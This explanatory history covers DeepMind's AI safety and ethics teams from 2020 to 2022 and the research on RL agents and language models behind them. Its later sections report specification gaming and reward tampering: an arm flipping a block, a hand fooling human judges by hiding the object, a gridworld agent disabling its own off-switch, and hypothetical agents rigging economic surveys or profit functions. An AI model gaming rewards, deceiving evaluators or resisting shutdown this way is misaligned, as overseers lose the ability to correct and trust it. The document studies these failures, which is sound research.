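# How DeepMind's safety and ethics teams divided work between language models and reinforcement-learning agents, 2020–2022

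## Background: DeepMind and the two kinds of AI system it studied

DeepMind is an artificial-intelligence (AI) laboratory in London, founded in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups of its researchers worked on AI safety and ethics, studying how AI systems go wrong and whose values they should serve. Much of the technical work dealt with either reinforcement-learning (RL) agents or large language models. An RL agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high numerical reward. A large language model learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Researchers in both areas wanted alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users want, but in 2020 the two kinds of system seemed to pose very different problems.

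### How an RL agent learns

The *state* is the situation the environment is in, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent observes the state, often incompletely. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as moving a piece, pushing a joystick or pressing a key. The *reward* is a number the agent receives afterwards. The *policy* is the rule that assigns probabilities to the agent's possible next actions based on what it has observed so far. In modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. Training adjusts the network to maximize total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

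Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a five-square corridor and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right end. At first its policy picks left or right at random, so it reaches the end only by luck. Each time it does, the training algorithm makes the moves that led there a little more probable. If the reward shrinks by a tenth with each move after the first, going straight to the right in four moves earns 0.9³, about 0.73, while a ten-move route earns 0.9⁹, about 0.39, so training gradually favours the direct route. The designer chooses the reward and does not program the route, so a badly chosen reward can teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

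Games suit this method because they come with a score. Answering emails or running a business does not, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, pointed out. A joint project of DeepMind and its American rival OpenAI had already produced a substitute. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned from the answers to put a number on each moment of behaviour, and the agent trained on those numbers while new comparisons kept coming in. If the numbers in two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

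$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two clips of behaviour have equal total rewards, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer each one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model's numbers until these predictions match people's choices, with some allowance for careless answers. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

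### How a language model learns

A language model first learns from a fixed body of text, without a reward or an environment. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.2. If the next token is "mat", the training algorithm computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.61 here and would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. It then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. Training repeats this process over a large part of the web.

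OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) convinced many people that training a model to predict text could produce something generally useful, which had not been obvious before. It introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could attempt new tasks from a written instruction or a few examples, with no further training, though it still struggled on some tests.

A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily help the person who typed it. On a web page, one question may be followed by another, so a good predictor may continue a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI narrowed this gap. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same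 prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the backflip method applied to text instead of video clips.

People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They were not noticeably less biased, and they still missed false premises in questions. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that they had aligned the models to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, which are much narrower than human values.

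### Why the difference mattered for safety

An RL agent's actions change what happens next, and training pushes it towards whatever earns reward, including things the designer never thought of. Sometimes that is the reason to use RL. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no human expert would have recommended, and it proved decisive. Other agents have earned reward by exploiting bugs in their simulators. Leike and colleagues discuss these two outcomes together because the same search produces both, and they differ only in whether they fit the user's intention.

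DeepMind researchers later defined two ways this goes wrong. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations even though its training feedback was correct (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022).

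A text predictor seemed neither to act nor to seek reward. Its guesses during training don't affect the text that comes next, and after training its output has no effect until somebody reads it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities had made the general point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which used a cleaning robot as its running example. They wrote that systems that only output a recommendation have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", unlike machines that control, for example, an industrial process.

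By March 2021 some people at DeepMind thought this had skewed the field. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) observed that writers on alignment had mostly assumed a system that acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world, and had paid comparatively little attention to systems that only produce text. They suggested that people perhaps thought such systems could do little serious harm, and they argued against that view. Their explanation was tentative, but the 2016 passage is direct evidence that the view existed.

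The contrast also holds fully only for a language model trained only to predict text. A model tuned with RLHF has a policy whose actions are tokens, and a reward model supplies its reward, so in principle it can game that reward like any other RL agent. If its output is connected to a web browser or a robot arm, it also acts on the world. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that such connections blurred their line between the two types, but they kept it because they thought text-only systems had risks of their own.

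### DeepMind at the start of 2020

DeepMind had become known for its agents. AlphaGo was followed by AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was the famous exception. DeepMind also did language research. In a flyer for the main computational-linguistics conference of July 2020, DeepMind (2020) listed its Language Team's topics, including translation, languages with little written data, and how groups of agents develop ways to communicate. The list did not include very large language models, although GPT-3 had appeared two months earlier.

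DeepMind described its own large language model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), nineteen months after GPT-3. In *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* (Fortune, 2021), Kahn noted that the lab had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft or even its sister company Google.

Godwin, a former DeepMind employee, gave organisational reasons for DeepMind's late start on large language models in the essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, written after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Godwin assumed that DeepMind had the skill and the money, but argued that GPT-3 had no clear target. A lab could be said to solve Go or protein folding, whereas nobody knew in advance how long GPT-3 would have to train before its results mattered, and the standard question-answering tests missed what was strange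 about using it. The work was also mostly engineering, done by a team with comparatively few academic stars. Godwin thought a lab that judged itself by papers in elite venues was very unlikely to put large resources into a project with no clear route into a journal like *Nature*. The project was also a gamble, because in 2019 nobody could be sure that better prediction of internet text would lead to anything remarkable. OpenAI, which many people then considered unfocused, had more reason to take the risk.

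This is one former employee's view in hindsight, and Godwin cites no meeting or rejected proposal, so the essay is better evidence about a culture than about a decision. A LessWrong review of a recent history of DeepMind supports some of this view. It quotes a passage in which Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, and his colleagues dismiss OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

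Hassabis has given a different reason, which concerns ideas more than organisation. He told Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, that he had misjudged what text could teach. He used to think that someone who had read all of Wikipedia would still not know what a glass weighs or that it smashes when it falls, and that a system would have to act in the world, or in a simulation of it, to learn such things. Researchers call this the grounding problem, and it is a direct argument for building agents. He came to think that language carries more grounding than he had supposed, partly because the people who give feedback on language models have lived in the world.

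This is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence, because Hassabis was admitting a mistake and his original business plan had already listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among influential errors. Both explanations could be true, since a founder who doubted language and a culture that prized new algorithms would have pushed DeepMind in the same direction.

### The safety agendas of 2018

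DeepMind's safety research developed within this agent-building lab. In September 2018 the lab's safety researchers started a blog, which Vika (2018) announced on LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. In the first post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted technical safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns the gap between what the designer intended and what they implemented. Robustness concerns whether the system keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance covers ways to check and control a system in operation.

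The lab's earlier set of small gridworld test environments had defined part of this precisely. Each world had a reward that the agent could observe and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. Worlds where the two differed posed specification problems, and worlds where they matched but the difficulty lay elsewhere posed robustness problems. Kenton and colleagues later remarked that Ortega and Maini also took their examples from video games and gridworlds.

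The scheme remained in use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts AI safety problems under the same three headings. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes monitoring and access control, which fall under assurance, to limit harm even if a model is misaligned.

Leike and colleagues set out the other agenda, a plan for working on the specification problem, in November 2018. They proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback to learn what to achieve, then using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. They assumed that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption seems safer. Readers can judge novels they could not write, and a computer can quickly check a proposed route that visits every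 point in a network once, though known methods may take exponentially long to find one.

Leike and colleagues reported mixed evidence on the first. They reproduced results from nine Atari games in which researchers had compared the learned reward with the true game score. The two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert and badly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In another test, a new agent trained against a reward model that no longer received human corrections, and the predicted score rose while the real score fell sharply. They called this gaming of the reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling" and hoped that continued human feedback would contain it.

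They proposed applying the method in stages to tasks that people cannot judge unaided. A user first trains an assistant on the easier job of helping to evaluate, then relies on that assistant while training a more capable agent, and so on. This was an early proposal for what researchers now call scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge alone. In one of their examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel while an assistant summarises the plot and tracks the characters, so the user does not have to read the whole book. They left open whether small errors at one stage would grow at the next.

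The 2018 agenda's two main examples, a novel and a research paper, were both text. The agenda used the vocabulary of agents but was never tied to games, and it carried over to language models with little change. Its lead author, Leike, moved to OpenAI, where by 2022 he was one of the two team leads on the work that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. He and his co-authors cited the 2018 agenda for their aim of training models to act as the user intends.

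Leike and colleagues deliberately left out the question of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh one user's against another's, which they called the preference payload. They argued that the method would work with any answer, given enough human feedback. In 2020, Iason Gabriel, an ethics researcher at DeepMind, questioned whether anyone could work on the technical problem separately from the moral one.

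## How the teams were organised

On its organisation chart, DeepMind did separate technical work from moral questions. Its ethics researchers had a unit of their own, Ethics and Society, which the lab had launched in 2017. Technical research on alignment took place in another group, Technical AGI Safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

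By May 2022 this technical group included two alignment teams. The Alignment Team generated approaches, and the Scalable Alignment Team tried to make the most promising ones work on the strongest models available. Because DeepMind's strongest models in 2022 were chiefly language models, the Scalable Alignment Team spent most of its time on large language models. For example, it helped build GopherCite, a version of Gopher that supports its answers with quotations. The Alignment Team did theory and smaller experiments, some of them with RL agents. The apparent division between language models and agents was a by-product of the division between generating approaches and scaling them.

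The Long-term Strategy and Governance group, led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, studied how institutions should handle advanced AI. Several language researchers worked on toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful output, and in 2021 Johannes Welbl, Amelia Glaese and colleagues published a study of ways to reduce it in language models.

| Group, about 2022 | Leader | Question | System it mostly used | Typical output |
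|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Team | Rohin Shah (by early 2023) | How can we stop an AI system knowingly acting against its designers' wishes? | Theory and smaller models | *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) |
| Scalable Alignment Team | Geoffrey Irving | How can an AI system do what people want when people struggle to judge its work? | Large language models | GopherCite (2022) |
| Ethics and Society | Unclear | Whose values should AI serve, and whom does it harm now? | Often none; language models by 2021 | Gabriel's 2020 paper on AI and values |
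| Long-term Strategy and Governance | Allan Dafoe | How should DeepMind and the world prepare for advanced AI? | None | Recommendations on norms and institutions |
| Toxicity researchers | Unclear | How can a language model produce less abusive text? | Language models | The 2021 toxicity study |

Irving's entry is the most certain, because Filan (2022), in the July podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, introduced him as the leader of the Scalable Alignment Team. Dafoe's title comes from *Allan Dafoe*, an undated profile on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre. Shah and Irving both signed the May 2022 hiring notice for the two alignment teams, which suggests that each represented one of them. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher on the Alignment Team, said explicitly in a talk in early 2023 that Shah led it.

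The last row is an inference from author lists. The toxicity researchers published together, but they may not have been a team with a name and a manager. Author lists are also the main evidence for who belonged to Ethics and Society.

There is much less public evidence for 2020 and 2021 than for 2022. The evidence for those earlier years is mostly papers, staff announcements and later recollections, so the 2022 chart may not have applied in 2020.

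### Three teams for agents in 2019

The last clear description of the older arrangement is a podcast interview from 16 December 2019, Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Leike described a technical AGI safety team with roughly three subteams. One modelled the incentives agents could have in different situations. Another tried to find out how some of DeepMind's best agents made decisions, by watching their behaviour and looking inside their neural networks. Leike led the agent alignment team, which was trying to scale up reward modelling, the method at the centre of his 2018 agenda.

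Leike also mentioned an ethics research team and a policy team. He said people elsewhere in the company worked on fairness, interpretability, inputs that attackers design to fool a network, and mathematical checks of how networks behave. He compared all this work to a portfolio, because nobody knew which approach would succeed.

All three technical subteams were thinking about agents. At that point, the split between work on agents and work on language models was between organisations. Leike said his team had "a special focus on agents", whereas he thought much of the discussion at OpenAI and at Ought, a small research organisation, concerned question-answering systems and tuning language models.

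### Three moves, 2019–2021

By March 2021 two senior researchers had crossed that line in opposite directions.

Irving came from OpenAI, where he says in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, names him as one of four main researchers on an OpenAI project in the second half of 2019, run by a team with nearly the same name. The project looked for ways that people without expertise could get correct and helpful answers from experts. The exact date of his move is uncertain, but it must have fallen between late 2019, when he was still working on that project, and March 2021, when he was a co-author of DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents*.

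Irving told Filan that at OpenAI he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had first worked on safety algorithms as thought experiments and toy mathematical models. Because the algorithms involved people and machines talking problems through, testing them properly meant using language. Irving "carried that forward" at DeepMind, where his first projects were purely about language.

According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, where he had worked on RLHF and the staged version of reward modelling. DeepMind therefore lost the leader of its agent alignment team at about the time it was acquiring a language-model programme from OpenAI.

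Rohin Shah, who came to lead the Alignment Team, did his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI (2020) announced in July that he had accepted a job at DeepMind and would start after finishing his doctorate. He says he joined late that year, and CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021), dated 1 January, places him on the technical AGI safety team.

His dissertation started from the observation that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so an AI system should be able to infer some of their preferences by looking at it. He had also started the *Alignment Newsletter* at CHAI, and that broad interest in other people's research suited a team that would run many small, very different projects.

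These three moves probably explain much of the 2022 division, since a group of this size depends heavily on who is in it. They may not explain all of it, because DeepMind does not seem to have said publicly how or when the three subteams of 2019 became the teams of 2022, and one of the old subjects survived the change. By early 2023 Tom Everitt was leading research inside the Alignment Team that used causal diagrams, partly to study agents' incentives.

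### Generating and scaling

Shah and Irving gave the fullest account of the new arrangement when they invited applications to both teams on 13 May 2022 (the date is from *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, Vika, 2022; Vika is Krakovna's forum name). They wrote that the Alignment Team worked on failures in which an AI system knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on how to make highly capable agents do what people want, even when people find it hard to know what that is. Very roughly, they wrote, one team generated approaches and the other made them scale.

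The Alignment Team ran many small projects at once. To start one, a researcher had to convince a manager that it would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) about as much as the researcher's other options would, and then find enough collaborators. Every project also needed a "theory of change", an explanation of how it would reduce that risk. This requirement was meant to stop researchers drifting into interesting conceptual work that had no bearing on the dangers they were worried about. Shah and Irving described the team's members as having such different research agendas and views of alignment that one would not normally expect them to work together.

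The Scalable Alignment Team had fewer projects and tested them on the strongest models it could get. The Alignment Team usually relied on conceptual arguments to judge whether a technique could plausibly scale. Shah and Irving acknowledged that although this let the Alignment Team move much faster, its researchers got less useful feedback from reality.

Figures that Irving gave Filan help to explain why work at full scale does not lend itself to many small projects. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and took up 140 gigabytes of memory, so it had to run across several machines. The team often tuned only about 20% of a model's layers, but for Chinchilla that would still mean around 14 billion parameters, or 28 gigabytes. Researchers commonly measure a model's uncertainty by tuning several copies and seeing where they disagree. Ten copies of those layers would need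 about 280 gigabytes, which Irving considered too much.

The teams' hiring reflected this difference. Only the Scalable Alignment Team advertised for software engineers, who did not need to know machine learning if they had experience with high-performance computing and large shared codebases. It also wanted cognitive scientists, because people judged the models' answers in its experiments and the designs had to account for how people reason and make mistakes. Shah and Irving wrote that many projects for engineers on the Alignment Team would use smaller models that posed less of an engineering challenge, although a few used DeepMind's largest language models.

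These choices led to the split between language models and reinforcement-learning agents. Scaling explains why Irving's team used very large models, but only partly explains why it preferred language. Irving had thought since his time at OpenAI that people mostly communicate what they want in words. If DeepMind's strongest model in 2022 had been a game-playing agent, he would presumably still have wanted a system that people could talk to.

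The division had exceptions on both sides. The Alignment Team's projects in May 2022 included tools for understanding how large language models work, and a study of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts, much later, to get new ones right. Neither is research on RL agents. Irving expected to apply his methods to models such as Flamingo, which takes in images as well as text. According to *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography published by the safety organisation LawZero, his team covered broad AGI safety as well as language-model safety.

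DeepMind's terminology did not cleanly separate language models from agents. The Scalable Alignment team worked mostly on language models, but *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, an undated job advertisement from the Chinchilla period, gives its goal as "to make highly capable agents do what humans want". The successful applicant would train "communication agents", which in practice meant tuned language models.

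According to the same advertisement, the Scalable Alignment Team was working with other groups towards "a unified overall strategy". Shah gave a different impression later in 2022, when he replied to *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey of the field by two outside observers, Thomas and Eli. He wrote that one could talk about the agendas of particular people on DeepMind's safety teams, but "there isn't really one 'unified agenda'". To illustrate this, he listed work the two teams had done since he joined, including aligning language models, understanding agency, making RL safer during learning, and stopping agents from earning reward by interfering with the process that produces it (reward tampering).

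These two statements can both be true, because the advertisement described the teams' long-term aims and Shah described their daily work. Shah's is the better description of the period up to 2022. After reading his comment, Thomas and Eli corrected their entry on DeepMind to say that no single agenda fits the alignment team.

### How many people, and who else

The two alignment teams were small. Krakovna estimated that they had about 20 to 25 full-time staff between them in 2022, not counting the strategy and governance team, and Thomas and Eli adopted her figure. They put DeepMind as a whole at more than 1,000 people, which would make the alignment teams at most about one employee in forty. They estimated that OpenAI, a much smaller company, had 30 alignment researchers. These numbers are all rough, and Thomas and Eli warned that their survey would contain mistakes, but Krakovna worked at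 DeepMind herself.

That count leaves out many people whose work related to safety. Thomas and Eli mentioned a separate machine-learning safety team at DeepMind that dealt with near-term risks. Leike's 2019 list of people working on fairness, attacks and verification points to similar work outside the AGI group. Some of the toxicity researchers may have belonged to the near-term team, but this is a guess, and the hiring notice doesn't contain enough information to confirm or rule it out.

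Strategy and Governance's job was to help DeepMind and the world prepare for advanced AI, according to *DeepMind is hiring Long-term Strategy & Governance researchers*. The team would map risks and opportunities from a long-term, global perspective, then identify actions, norms and institutions that could improve decisions about the technology. It wanted expertise in technical AI and in fields from political science and economics to history and philosophy. Dafoe had taught at Yale and Oxford, and CSER also lists him as president of the Centre for the Governance of AI and co-founder of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

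When the team advertised for researchers, Irving commented publicly in support. He saw governance and technical safety as linked problems, and he wanted the two groups to work closely enough to design rules and alignment methods together. He said the same applied to the ethics team. By early 2023 there was a joint project on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including whether it could do something dangerous. Mary Phuong led these for the Alignment Team, and Krakovna's talk also listed them under Strategy and Governance.

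Ethics and Society is harder to describe from the outside. Shah and Irving named it among the groups that the Scalable Alignment Team worked with closely, alongside DeepMind's language teams. They also welcomed applicants whose main concern was the present-day harms of language models, as long as the applicants were excited about removing harms that people find difficult to notice. A subtle bias could interest both groups, because the ethics researchers cared about who suffers from a model's mistakes and whose values it serves, and Irving's team needed cases in which human judges would miss the mistake.

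### What the author lists add

The papers that Shah and Irving chose to represent the Scalable Alignment Team are good evidence that the boundaries between teams were loose. Shah and Irving said the work involved extensive collaboration with other teams, and the papers' author lists support this.

*Alignment of Language Agents*, the March 2021 safety paper that argued against neglecting text-only systems, is first on their list. Its six authors were Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Vladimir Mikulik and Irving. Weidinger and Gabriel were ethics researchers. By early 2023 Everitt and Mikulik were leading projects on the Alignment Team, and Kenton had worked with its members to publish threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could come to cause a catastrophe. Of the six, the later evidence clearly places only Irving on the Scalable Alignment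 Team.

GopherCite has a similar history. Filan names Jacob Menick, Maja Trebacz and Mikulik as its first authors, and Mikulik was running the Alignment Team's interpretability work by early 2023. He may have changed teams after GopherCite, or he may have worked across teams from the start. The author list doesn't show which, because it records who worked together but not who managed whom.

The Scalable Alignment team was just as closely connected to the ethics and toxicity researchers. ML Anthology's index of Geoffrey Irving's papers includes one that he wrote with Weidinger, Gabriel, William Isaac and four researchers who had worked on the 2021 toxicity study: Welbl, Glaese, Sumanth Dathathri and Lisa Anne Hendricks. Glaese also led one of the team's main projects, as first author of the paper on Sparrow, a dialogue system that DeepMind described in September 2022 and that Krakovna counted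 as Scalable Alignment work in her talk.

Safety researchers also worked with the people who built DeepMind's language models. The same index lists Irving on a 28-author paper about improving language models by letting them retrieve passages from a huge store of text. Menick and Jack Rae, lead author of the Gopher paper, are also on it. Irving described Gopher to Filan as work "on the capabilities front", and he accepted that some of his own safety research could speed up AGI.

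The best evidence for the Alignment Team is a forum post from 1 November 2022, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which Vika included in her collection of the team's writing. Kenton, Shah, David Lindner, Vikrant Varma, Krakovna, Phuong, Ramana Kumar and Elliot Catt wrote it. Most of them worked on the theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe, and the group overlaps much less with the people who wrote the toxicity and model-building papers. The Alignment Team tended to collaborate with other groups. Thomas and Eli describe a causal incentives group that DeepMind shared with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Shah and Irving mention a two-hour alignment workshop that the team had recently held for more than 100 people.

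This organisation later changed. In early 2024 Irving left to become research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, 2024). Shah stayed and leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the Google DeepMind team that works on existential risk from AI, according to Farquhar and Shah's *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (2026).

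## The case for studying reinforcement-learning agents

All three technical safety subteams that Leike described in 2019 studied agents, partly because they worked at a lab that built them. The researchers also argued, roughly, that advanced AI would be valuable mainly because it would act to achieve goals, such as driving a car to an address or running a trading desk, and that developers would train such systems with reward. They believed that training with reward goes wrong in recognisable ways, and that researchers could reproduce those failures with few resources in small simulated worlds before anyone built a system powerful enough to do harm. Each step is open to dispute, and no single paper defended them all.

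### Goals, reward and small worlds

The group's papers supported the claim about goals mostly with examples. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a national economy and earns reward from a mixture of statistics, including unemployment and inflation. It might find a way to influence the surveys so that reported unemployment falls while nobody finds work. Another hypothetical agent runs most of a trading firm and subtly changes the function that computes its profit, and the firm loses a great deal of money before anyone notices. In both cases the danger comes from a system that acts in the world for a long time and has many options. Kumar and colleagues conceded that their most alarming example, an AI manager that seizes control of the company it runs, would need machine-learning systems very different from those of the time.

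*Reward is enough* (2021), a paper by the RL researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, made the strongest version of the claim about reward. TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) summarised it as saying that intelligence will emerge from sticking to reward maximisation, not from formulating and solving complicated problems. On this view, an agent that needs sight, language and movement to earn reward will develop them, so nobody has to engineer each one. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, gives the hypothesis as the idea that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence. This claim is weaker, because a good theory of intelligence need not provide a practical way to build it.

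*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a published reply to Silver and his co-authors, disputed their assumption that reward is a single number. They thought one number could represent weighted mixtures of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases. The dispute matters for safety because, if one number represents everything the designer wants, an error in it can affect everything the agent does.

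Most of the safety researchers' work on agents came before Silver's thesis in *Reward is enough* and relied only on the weaker assumption that some powerful systems would learn from reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treated it as an open question whether RL could scale safely or whether safe AGI would need a different paradigm. That question became more urgent if Silver's thesis was right.

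*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made the argument for studying agents in small worlds, using a set of test environments with a visible reward and a hidden score. The agent walks around a grid of at most ten by ten cells, gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for every step. In one world, the route runs through a corridor tile that, half the time, freezes the agent until the episode ends, as if someone had switched it off. A button elsewhere disables the tile. The detour to press it loses the agent a few points, but leaving the tile active means a one-in-two chance of missing the 50, so an agent that maximises reward learns to press the button without being programmed to avoid being switched off.

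In a world this simple, learning the task is easy, so if the agent misbehaves, the cause is more likely its objective than a lack of skill. Leike and his co-authors called such worlds "minimal safety checks" because an algorithm that fails there is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated real setting, where testing is much harder. They hoped a shared test suite would speed up safety research as shared data sets had sped up image recognition. They also trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still uses these worlds, now with language models as the agents.

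### Specification gaming

The best evidence that reward training goes wrong came from researchers who were working on other problems. By the time Krakovna and colleagues published their 2020 post on specification gaming, they had collected about 60 cases in which a system satisfied its stated objective without doing what its designers intended.

In one case a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Stacking is hard to learn if the only reward comes at the end, so the designers added a reward for an intermediate step, grasping the red block. They judged whether the arm had picked the block up by the height of its bottom face, and gave a fixed reward if that face was more than 3 centimetres up. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward without any lifting or stacking.

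A reader on LessWrong asked why the arm had not put the upside-down red block on the blue one, which would have raised its bottom face higher. The post had given the impression that more height meant more reward. Krakovna and colleagues explained that the reward was fixed, so extra height would not have increased it. A better description of the task would also require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget one of these conditions, because a person asked to stack two blocks would not think of flipping one.

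The other case comes from the 2017 project that taught a simulated robot to backflip from people's choices between clips. In one task, a simulated robotic hand had to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to the judges to be holding it. The judges preferred those clips and the reward model learned to score them highly, so the agent could get a high reward without grasping anything. The designers had used human judgement to avoid writing down a wrong condition, but the judges were wrong about what they saw. More feedback can correct a reward model only if the judges can see the mistake, for instance from another camera angle.

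Krakovna and colleagues wrote the post for machine-learning researchers, particularly those in RL, and tried to reconcile two attitudes to such behaviour. Someone testing a learning algorithm on a video game doesn't care whether the agent wins through a loophole, and may be pleased with its ingenuity, but someone who wants the blocks stacked does care. Given the same slightly wrong reward, a weak algorithm may never find the loophole, while a strong one may find an intricate solution far from the one intended. So the better RL gets, the more accurately people have to specify what they want, which is the main reason for studying the problem early.

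Designers can sometimes use theory to identify dangerous rewards in advance. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A known form of bonus avoids this. The designer assigns a number to every state, such as the boat's progress along the course, and the bonus for each move is the change in that number. A boat that circles back to its starting point then gains nothing overall (leaving aside the discount on later rewards), because it loses on the return whatever it gained on the way out. Points for green blocks do not have this form, so the agent earns more reward with every lap.

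Other agents exploited bugs in their simulators. One simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argued that such cases matter outside simulators because the underlying problem was a false assumption the designers had made about the world, which the agent's search found. They expected readers to find the cases amusing but irrelevant, since the real world has no simulator bugs. But someone who trains a system to manage road traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes.

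The traffic system can also fail in a different way, through reward tampering. It can earn high ratings by giving useful directions, or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Nudging them changes the preferences used to judge the system. In the Lego case the designers wrote a bad reward, and in the grasping case people gave bad feedback, but tampering can happen even when the reward and the feedback are both right to begin with.

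One LessWrong commenter doubted that the distinction was natural and asked why anyone would need to worry about the rest if a reward perfectly captured the human idea of the task. Krakovna and colleagues replied that designers would still have to make correct assumptions about the environment when implementing that reward and keep the agent from interfering with the implementation.

### An agent that can reach its own feedback

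Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors classified tampering by what the agent interferes with. It may change the reward function itself, by altering the program that computes the reward or by influencing the feedback that trains it. It may instead corrupt the information the function receives, as a person might by putting a photograph in front of a security camera. As a partly real example of the first kind, they noted that some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could in principle use to set its own score. They thought current agents were mostly incapable of serious tampering. One possible exception, a hypothesis they took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was that social-media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes".

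Ordinary RL experiments cannot show this behaviour, because the simulator delivers the reward through a channel outside the simulated world, where the agent cannot interfere with it. Kumar and colleagues built REALab to remove that protection. It is a set of three-dimensional worlds, made with the Unity game engine, in which an agent with a first-person view collects apples. It has no separate reward channel, so feedback passes through objects in the world, which the researchers called registers.

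Their main register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset. To send the agent a score, the system moves the offset block until the distance between the blocks equals that score. The agent then receives the actual distance as its score, but it can also push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving the offset block corrupts one reading, because the system repositions that block for the next score. Moving the base block corrupts every later reading, because the system places the offset block relative to the base's original position. The first distortion is brief, like a user clicking the wrong rating, and the second is permanent, like a user's preferences changing.

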